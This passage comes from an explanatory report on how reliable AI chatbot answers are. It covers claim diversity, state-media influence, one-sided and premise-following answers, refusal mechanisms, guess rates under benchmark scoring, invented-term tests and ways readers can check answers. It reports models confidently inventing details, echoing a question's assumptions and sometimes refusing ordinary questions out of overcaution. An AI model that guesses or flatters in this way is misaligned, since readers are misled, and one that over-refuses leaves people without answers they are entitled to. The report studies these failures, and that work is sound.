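Weighting the papers doesn't necessarily help. Cheng and colleagues recalculated their results by multiplying each score by the paper's citations and by a factor that favours newer techniques. In the made-up example, weighting by citations could increase A's lead, because the ten related papers would probably cite one another. The researchers note that their method doesn't distinguish supportive citations from critical ones.

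Their recalculation also shifted support away from crystal vibrations as the mechanism in pure elements such as lead, which is suspicious because these elements are the textbook examples of that mechanism. The researchers suggest that the weighting may reveal "emerging reinterpretations", but it seems at least as likely that the formula undervalues old experiments that settled the question. The setting they used gives a technique introduced in 1986 only about 14% of the weight of one introduced in 2026.

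### A narrower range of claims than the web

A reader can't weigh a position that the answer leaves out. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different claims models make about a topic. The study covered 27 models released between 2023 and 2025, including GPT-5, and 155 topics, some controversial (such as nuclear weapons) and some not. Each model wrote about each topic in response to 200 differently worded requests. The researchers broke the answers into 69.5 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

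They then calculated the diversity of the claims with a formula that ecologists use for species:

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of claims that belong to group *i*. If a model makes four different claims equally often, *D* is 4. If one of the four accounts for 85% of its claims and the others for 5% each, *D* is 1.8. The score therefore drops when a model keeps repeating one claim, even if it occasionally makes others.

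Nearly all the models made less diverse claims than the first 20 usable pages of a Google search. Average diversity (*D*) was about 1,050 for models answering from memory and 1,790 for models given extracts from those pages. The estimate for the pages was about 2,370, with a margin of error of nearly 1,300. The comparison probably understates the web's advantage, because 20 pages were too few to cover the full range of claims online, and the models had 200 attempts at each topic. Someone who reads a single answer sees far less than the 200 answers contain.

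In three of the four families, newer models produced more diverse claims than older ones. Smaller models produced more diverse claims than larger ones, but some of that extra variety could come from errors, because small models make more mistakes and the measure counts false claims along with true ones. Greater diversity alone is therefore not a good reason to choose a small model for a contested topic, and Wright and colleagues accept that diversity needs to be considered alongside accuracy. A diverse set of claims may also leave out one side of a dispute, since ten facts about the history of nuclear weapons add more to the score than one argument against them.

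The researchers also compared models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims matched the English articles significantly better for topics from five of eight countries, with no clear difference for the other three. A model can thus leave out a view that is common in one country because few people have written about it in English.

### Answers that depend on the language

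The language of the question can also affect which side an answer favours. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines whether governments that control their countries' media also influence chatbots through what the models learn in training. The propaganda tests described earlier looked mainly at false stories that chatbots might find online.

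The researchers found that 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but the share was as high as 24% among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from this material 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that their developers had trained them on it too.

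To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained an older open model, Llama 2 13B, on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The researchers then asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing the original language, and rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons.

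A comparison of 37 countries also found that, where the media were less free, asking in the country's main language tended to produce answers more favourable to its government than asking in English. The language made little difference where the media were freest.

The experiment with Llama shows that state media can change a model's answers, but concentrated extra training may have a stronger effect than the same documents scattered through trillions of words. The comparison of countries shows only a correlation. A model's answers in Chinese could also differ because of later training or other Chinese text. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of their studies could prove the claim alone. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that the language of a question and the region where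 the model was developed both affect how it rates political figures, and that the two influences are hard to separate.

Thousands of articles that follow one government's script are effectively a single source. Someone who asks about a political dispute in only one language may see no sign that the answer would be different in another.

### One-sided answers

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search tools and "deep research" assistants, which run many searches and write a long report. It used 168 questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on public debates. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for the position implied by the question and one against it.

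The table shows the results for August 2025. The middle column is a rough estimate, calculated from the average length of each system's answers and the share of statements relevant to the question.

| System | Relevant statements per answer | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 124 | 55% |
| You.com, deep research | 24 | 63% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 7 | 63% |
| GPT-5, web search | 14 | 70% |
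| Gemini, deep research | 3 | 80% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 5 | 95% |

Systems that made more relevant statements were generally less one-sided, perhaps because a longer answer has more chances to include an opposing point. The test is very lenient, since a report with 123 statements on one side and one on the other would pass.

In another respect the test is harsh, because many of the questions were leading. One asked "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A system that lists reasons has answered the question, though a better answer would also challenge the premise. When given two versions of a question with opposite assumptions, GPT-5's deep research mode sometimes gave one-sided answers that agreed with the assumption each time. The evidence was the same for both versions, so the wording must have determined the answer.

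The deep research systems usually hedged their one-sided answers. Between 0% and 20% of their answers were both one-sided and expressed with the highest level of confidence on the scale. Perplexity's ordinary search did worse: more than 83% of its answers were one-sided, and over 90% of its answers expressed the highest level of confidence.

Newer tests confirm that a model's answer depends on what it is asked to do. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), researchers told models to answer yes or no, and the models gave balanced answers at most 11% of the time and usually not at all. They were most likely not to follow the instruction when asked about abortion and LGBT rights.

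Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested what happens when someone does ask for balance. They took 200 questions on 20 disputed American issues from Reddit and collected the usual answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Then 7,434 Americans gave their own positions and rated the answers. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

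| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
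| GPT-5.4, both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People approved of the balanced answer almost as much as one that argued only for their own side. So a simple instruction can produce an answer that both sides consider reasonable on most issues. Abortion was an exception. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side.

Readers' approval doesn't show that an answer is accurate or complete. The researchers also chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing.

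### When two sides are too many

Some participants objected to balance itself. One wrote of the answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". People can reasonably disagree about vouchers, but the objection is much stronger for settled facts. An answer that gave equal space to the claims that vaccines do and don't cause autism would pass a test for one-sidedness but misinform the reader. Science communication researchers call this false balance and have long warned that it makes people underestimate how much scientists agree.

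Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models drift into false balance when a user expresses doubt about climate change, vaccine safety or evolution. The study measured how often 135,000 answers from three small open models contained phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented two sides.

None of the models shifted to false balance. When the user was strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus as it did with a neutral user. Qwen 2.5 7B also became somewhat more assertive, though its tone softened, and Mistral 7B hardly changed.

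The results were less reassuring for vaccines, where Llama rebutted myths less firmly when the user was sceptical. Over five rounds of growing pressure in conversations about climate change, Llama became firmer in correcting myths but less firm in stating basic facts. The study judged answers by counting phrases, which is a crude method, and larger models may behave differently, so it doesn't rule out false balance in the chatbots most people use.

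Whether an answer should give two sides depends on the question. People who ask whether their country should build more nuclear power stations need the competing arguments, because the choice depends partly on values, while people who ask whether burning coal adds carbon dioxide to the air need a plain yes. Many debates contain both kinds of question, and a summary can state the facts firmly while presenting the arguments about what to do.

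These tests defined balance in two ways. Venkit and colleagues expected every answer to a debate question to present both sides, which software can check easily. Guo and colleagues expected several perspectives only where specialists disagree, which is a better standard but requires specialists to apply it. For example, an automatic test would have credited NotebookLM's answer about electron pairs for including s-wave pairing, but the specialists recognised that later research had overturned the evidence the answer cited.

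## Does the AI show when it is out of its depth?

AI models sometimes show when they are out of their depth, and some do so far more reliably than others. In tests from autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4%. The wording of a request also affects whether a model shows its limits. In another 2026 test, Gemini 3.6 Flash explained 42% of made-up technical terms as if they were real when asked what they meant, but said that only 6% were real when asked whether they existed.

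The length of an answer doesn't show whether the AI knows the subject well, since GPT-5 wrote nearly as much about obscure rivers as about famous ones. Readers have to look for other warnings, such as a refusal or a hedge.

### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

A model fresh from pre-training has little tendency to admit ignorance, and developers train it to do so afterwards. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku supplied "pickleball", although Batkin is not a known athlete. When someone asked the same model in a chat which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no record of him.

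Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer or decline. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept. Some features push the model towards declining, and these are active by default whenever a user asks something in a chat. Familiar names activate other features, which suppress the tendency to decline. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* calls this mechanism a "hallucination inhibition circuit".

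The researchers tested the explanation by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave an uncertain answer.

The mechanism for declining to answer fails when a name is familiar to the model but it lacks the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had partly activated the familiar-name features, and when the researchers suppressed those features, the model declined. When asked for a paper by a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

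So the model's tendency to decline depends on whether the name appeared often in its training data, but the reader needs to know whether the model has learned the fact. This may be another reason models make plausible errors about obscure details of famous people's lives.

The evidence comes from a few prompts on one fairly old model. The researchers had to make large changes to the features to see an effect, and strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They have therefore probably found only part of the mechanism. Another team found similar signals in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. In Arabic, that model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the familiarity signals still worked the same way, which suggests these signals track recognition and not correctness.

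A model's internal state can also be a better guide to whether a question is answerable than its response. *Abstention Geometry* describes a signal inside Llama 3.1 8B that reflects whether a question has an answer. The signal is separate from the model's tendency to decline, so the model may answer even when the signal indicates that the question has no answer.

### Why guessing pays

The OpenAI researchers who extended the theorem about facts seen once argue that models keep guessing because developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

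Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 8 right and 32 wrong. If a test counts only correct answers, the model that guesses scores higher, 68 to 60, although a reader would be better off with the model that declined.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

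*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the expected score of a guess. Declining always scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point (*t* = 50%) | Lose 3 points (*t* = 75%) | Lose 9 points (*t* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
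| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper states the penalty at 75% as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) With a one-point penalty, the guesser in the example would score 68 − 32 = 36, below the model that declined.

The researchers reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing invented details. The researchers doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will help while the best-known tests still reward guessing, so they want the best-known tests to penalise wrong guesses too. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the tests still reward guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

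The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only which behaviour earns the highest score. The researchers did not train models under different scoring rules to see how much the rules matter. Their scheme also treats an answer as right, wrong or missing, while a summary allows more options. A model with low confidence in a birthday could write "in autumn" or leave the date out, and a test would have to reward those choices as well.

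### How often do current models guess?

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does penalise errors. It covers factual questions in several economically important fields. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries the one-point penalty in the table above. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at the test's launch that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one.

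The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals, so "guess rate" would be a clearer name. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, but it got only 20% of all the questions wrong, and only 25% of the answers it gave were wrong.

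A model's guess rate *h* covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, so a model with accuracy *a* gives wrong answers to *h*(1 − *a*) of all questions. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy can be calculated from their main scores of 48 and 54. For illustration, the table assumes an accuracy of 60% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Guess rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
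|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 60% (assumed) | 24% | 16% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 50% (assumed) | 2% | 48% | 4% |

The guess rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the other three rates come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Astra and Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort, and Carbon ran at high effort.

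Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon did, but the answers it gave were about three times as likely to be wrong. Carbon would be safer for someone who can't check each answer, though someone who can might prefer Opus 5.5.

Guess rates can change quickly between versions. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% in late 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The later GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know.

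The published figures do not sort questions by the popularity of their subjects, but the same guess rate produces more wrong answers on obscure subjects, where the model knows less. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about famous subjects correctly but only 30% of those about obscure ones, and has a guess rate of 59% for both. It will give wrong answers to 6% of the questions about famous subjects and 41% of those about obscure ones. With a guess rate of 4%, the figures would be 0.4% and 3%.

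A model's guess rate may also be lower for obscure subjects than for famous ones, as it was for GPT-4 in Sun and colleagues' test. The familiar-name mechanism would have the same effect.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Testing how models handle very rare subjects is hard because researchers need to know the right answers themselves. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about 62,411 made-up terms and names, so any detail a model gives about them is invented.

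The researchers invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "levamisole dermatitis" by combining parts of real ones. They made up names of events and other things in a similar way, such as "Delta Air train crash". They discarded anything that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked whether each remaining item existed and what it meant, and also asked about dates and places. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer treated the item as real without enough warning.

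The table shows how often that happened for a sample of 1,060 terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

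Every model in the table did worse when asked what the term meant, with its existence taken for granted. "Tell me about X" also takes X's existence for granted, and people who ask for summaries rarely ask first whether X exists.

Some of these inventions are more reasonable than others. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is a real condition, so a model could sensibly explain "levamisole dermatitis" as a skin reaction to the drug. That counts as a failure unless the answer makes clear that it is an inference, which may be one reason questions about meaning produced more failures than questions about dates. A web search also suggested that about 5% of a sample of the supposedly made-up terms exist, but removing them hardly changed the results.

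Bigger and newer models were not consistently better. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model explained 51% of the terms as if they were real, about twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter version. Specialised training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical model, failed on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it was based on. But SaulLM, a legal model, failed on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

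To test whether made-up concepts can stand in for rare ones, Jung and Gonen also asked models about real concepts that were either rare (appearing at most 15 times in the documents) or common (at least 500 times). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, refusal rates for made-up concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts and at 0.31 with those for common ones. Models also tended to decline in similar ways for made-up and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a different term.

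A model that readily explains things that don't exist will probably also be slow to decline questions about rare things that do. But failure rates for imaginary disorders don't apply to rare ones, because a model may still explain a real disorder correctly.

Chatbots invented information slightly more often when a made-up item closely resembled a real one, with a correlation of about 0.2. This fits the idea that familiarity stops chatbots from declining to answer, but the relationship is weak. Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search often helps chatbots decline, because a search for a made-up term finds nothing. Search may help less with a rare but real subject, for which it could return a few poor pages.

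### Near-certain and wrong

Users normally never see the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, but software can use it as a warning. If that probability is only 30%, for example, a program could flag or withhold the answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found that the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot makes this warning less reliable.

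The researchers compared five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after this later training, known as post-training. The 22,267 test questions included 12,509 from PopQA, which has many obscure facts, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities of its tokens and called the answer near-certain if the average was at least 95%. The models gave 10 to 35 times as many near-certain wrong answers after post-training as before.

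The models were nearly certain of a wrong answer about twice as often on PopQA as on TriviaQA. The next table shows the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, calculated from the counts for four of the models after post-training.

| Model | PopQA (more rare facts) | TriviaQA (more common facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 3% |

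Before post-training, the share was below 2% for all four models on both sets. Even a near-certain answer is less trustworthy when the fact is rare, though PopQA's questions also differ in style from TriviaQA's, which may explain part of the gap. Within PopQA, near-certain errors were most concentrated among subjects with 10 to 10,000 page views a month.

Huang and colleagues blame overconfidence on a common kind of post-training that trains a model to prefer one of two answers. The procedure widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities without limit, even if the model has no information about the subject. When they added a limit while training Mistral 7B, the number of wrong answers given with near certainty fell by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

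The exact figures are doubtful because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One lists 1,768 near-certain errors for Qwen3 8B after post-training and another lists 924. The tables also conflict on whether post-training made the models more or less accurate overall, but they all show near-certain errors becoming at least ten times as common. The researchers told the chatbots to reply with only a name, which discouraged replies such as "I don't know". They also tested no large commercial models.

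### What refusals, hedges and repeated answers reveal

A refusal to answer is useful evidence that a model is out of its depth. In Jung and Gonen's test, most models declined much more often when asked about made-up concepts than about common ones. But a refusal is weaker evidence when the model is overcautious. Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen models were among the least likely to invent things, but they also declined relatively often when asked about real and common concepts.

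The text around a refusal may still be wrong. The researchers found false claims in 17% of the 64 refusals they read. Qwen 3 8B, for example, said there seemed to be no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", but then described a derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta in 2017.

An answer is evidence that a model knows the subject only if the model readily declines questions. By the figures above, about 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers were right, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 5.5. An answer from GPT-6.2 Astra would be even weaker evidence, unless its accuracy is much higher than the assumed 60%. These percentages apply to AA-Omniscience's questions and would probably be lower for rarer subjects.

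Hedges and statements of confidence are harder to interpret, especially if the user asked for them. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, telling a model to express uncertainty removed only about 6% of its near-certain errors, but also about a third of its correct answers. Asking models to review their answers worked no better, and one model abandoned 98% of its correct answers. A chatbot that backs down when challenged may therefore have been right.

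None of these tests measured whether a current chatbot's answers are more likely to be right when it says something like "I'm fairly sure" unprompted. The tests also covered one question at a time, while a summary may contain 27 claims. A general caution at the end of a summary doesn't show which claims are doubtful.

Different answers to the same question are a better sign of guessing. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Consistent answers can still be wrong. When Huang and colleagues repeated questions that models had answered wrongly with near certainty, the models usually gave the same wrong answer. Among near-certain answers, agreement between repeated attempts was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong.

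## How should a reader decide how much to trust an answer?

Readers can better judge an answer by considering how the chatbot produced it, how many independent accounts of the subject exist, and whether specialists disagree. The answer's wording is a poor guide. Asking the same question again exposes many invented details, and opening the links shows whether the pages support the claims. Neither check shows whether a page is itself wrong, so an important claim needs a second, independent source.

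People usually ask for a summary because they don't know the subject, which also makes it hard for them to notice mistakes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

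The researchers took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and calculated how often the right one had the higher rating. Random ratings would score 50%. They did the same with the model's internal probabilities, which users don't see.

| Model | People's ratings | Model's internal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 75% |
| PaLM 2 | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 78% |

The models' probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, and very little of it reached the people reading the explanations.

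A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third set of answers had no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a particular problem for obscure subjects, since models can write as much about them as about famous ones.

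People's own knowledge didn't help much either. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who doubts an answer should look it up instead of replacing it with a guess.

These models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Everyday users would probably be less overconfident than the people in the study because they would see fewer wrong answers, but it's less clear that they would be better at spotting them. Asking a chatbot how sure it is isn't enough to identify wrong answers, because *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are still more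 confident than accurate on average.

General scepticism doesn't fully protect readers from being swayed by an AI summary. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read AI summaries alongside user reviews and ranked the summaries as less helpful. But the summaries were the stronger influence on their decisions about twice as often as they reported.

### A wrong summary can change what people remember

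A summary can mislead even people who have seen the facts for themselves. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then took a memory test.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an analysis of 328 people. Those who had read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50% on average. People remembered other details well, and 96.6% correctly recalled whether the scene took place by day or at night.

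Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes a study in which researchers told some people that an AI had written a summary and others that a person had. It reports that this made no difference to how flawed summaries affected their memory, and that people who trusted AI less were no better protected.

Part of the gap between the two groups may exist because the accurate summaries refreshed people's memories. The researchers also planted the wrong sign themselves by editing AI-written summaries, so the experiment shows how such an error affects readers but not how often it occurs. In a separate test, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the two videos, and 19 left out the collision. Two short animations are too few to give a general error rate, and summarising a video is a different task from summarising text.

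In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) ran a study of 432 people using an AI-written police report. Errors in the report distorted people's memories of the incident. Two safeguards helped, including having people actively review the report, but Spearing and colleagues describe the protection as only partial.

Someone reading about a rare disorder for the first time has no prior knowledge to contradict the summary, so they may be even less likely to notice an error. They should check the summary against a source rather than rely on what sounds right. Anyone who already knows something about the subject could write it down before reading the summary, though none of these studies tested that.

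### Deciding what kind of check an answer needs

Readers should first work out whether the answer came from the chatbot's memory, a document or a search. If they supplied no document and the answer has no links, it probably came from memory. Links suggest that the chatbot searched, but it may still have written some sentences from memory, so a sentence without a link deserves extra caution. If readers supplied a document, they can search its text to see whether it mentions the topic.

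Next, readers should estimate how many independent accounts exist of the particular fact they need, since even a famous river can have a tributary that few people have written about. The number of search results is a poor guide, because automatically generated pages can produce thousands of results for a tiny community in Texas. It is better to open four or five results and check whether each contains details that the others lack. Pages that share the same sentences, or the same odd figure, have probably copied one another.

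Readers should then find out whether specialists disagree. If they ask a chatbot for "both sides", it may make a settled question look open by presenting two. It is better to ask "Do specialists disagree about this, and if so about what?", because the chatbot can then answer no. A recent review article or a statement from a professional body is better evidence than the chatbot's reply. Niche topics may have neither, and readers may have to compare two small studies directly.

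The answers to these questions show which errors are most likely, and so which of the following checks to use.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again in a new conversation | Details that the model guessed | Errors that the model repeats, and false pages that every system reads |
| Open the link | Claims that the page doesn't support, and pages about the wrong subject | Errors on the page, and facts left out of the answer |
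| Find a second source that didn't copy the first | Misprints and invented pages | Mistakes that both sources made |
| Search for the title of a reference | Invented papers | Real papers that don't support the claim |
| Compare the summary with the supplied document | Additions, omissions and conclusions that are too broad | Errors in the document |
| Ask the question with the opposite assumption | Answers that follow the user's wording | Which side has the better evidence |
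| Read a specialist's review | Missing evidence and outdated views | Later findings, and the reviewer's own bias |

### Asking again

An answer that keeps changing is probably a guess, as with the three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. Software asks the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "16 km" and "about ten miles" count as the same answer. It then takes the natural logarithm of *D*, the diversity score that Wright and colleagues used for models' claims. If all ten answers give a river's length as 16 km, *D* is 1 and the entropy is 0. If they give five different lengths, twice each, *D* is 5 and the entropy is 1.6, which suggests guessing.

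A reader can do a rough version of this by asking the same question three times, each time in a new conversation. In a single conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of its input and may influence the next one.

The table uses made-up figures to show how much a reader can learn from agreement between repeated answers. In both cases, the model has learned half of the details it gives and guesses the rest. It repeats the learned details correctly, while its guesses change each time.

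| | Mostly guesses | Mostly repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Details the model knows | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses that change each time | 40% | 10% |
| Errors that it repeats each time | 10% | 40% |
| Details that agree in all three answers | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those that are right | 83% | 56% |

If most errors are guesses, a detail that appears in all three attempts at a question is much more trustworthy than one the reader has seen only once. Agreement between attempts adds very little if most errors are repeated ones, which are likely when the training text contains a common misprint or a search keeps returning the same false page. As described earlier, Huang and colleagues found that agreement was of little use when a model's confidence in its answer was already extremely high.

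Asking a different company's chatbot gives a somewhat more independent answer. But chatbots are often trained on the same text and retrieve the same pages. For example, both ChatGPT and Google repeated the BBC reporter's invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists.

Comparing several answers may also reveal some omissions. If only one of three accounts of a disorder mentions a serious complication, the reader can look it up. Comparison won't reveal a complication that all three leave out.

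### Opening the links

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, then used a model to test whether the cited pages supported the statements in each answer. At least one cited page supported 74% of the statements from Qwen Chat, 83% from GPT-4o, 85% from GPT-5 and 86% from Perplexity. A reader who opened the links would therefore have found that roughly one statement in seven to one in four was unsupported, depending on the chatbot.

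The researchers also checked whether the supporting sources were reputable, using published ratings of about 8,000 websites, supplemented with categories such as government sites and research publications. Credible sources supported 81% to 87% of the chatbots' statements for health claims, but only 53% to 67% for local claims, which often circulate in languages other than English.

When GPT-5 answered questions about local claims, at least one cited page supported 83% of its statements, but a credible source supported only 64%. Sources rated as unreliable supported 3%, so most of the remaining support must have come from pages without a clear rating. A small local newspaper may be accurate and still have no rating, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 relied on bad sources. But a reader who opens the link to check a local story will often find a site they can't judge by its name.

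In that case, the reader has to find out who published the page and where its information came from. A page that cites a survey or an official record gives them another source to check. A figure without a source might be a misprint.

A single bad source can affect much of an answer. Qwen Chat rarely cited unreliable sites, but when it cited at least one, such sites supported about 60% of the factual statements in the answer. In its propaganda test, NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a false story than in those that did debunk one. The sources may have caused the failures, or the hardest stories may have had fewer reliable sources to cite.

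Opening every link in an answer can take longer than reading about the subject directly. GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per conversation, compared with 6 for Perplexity. It makes sense to check only the two or three claims the reader intends to use.

### Sending the chatbot back to the evidence

Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy expert who commented on NPR's test, recommends asking a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question. After the first answer, he tells it to look at the evidence and the sources and then give a summary. He told NPR that the second response is usually better and that asking for it is "almost always worth doing".

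Caulfield based his advice on his experience and gave no figures. It is compatible with the finding by Huang and colleagues that models asked to review their answers often abandoned correct ones, because those models had no search tool and so had no new information on a second attempt. A chatbot that searches the web again can find a page it missed or detect that all its sources trace back to one press release.

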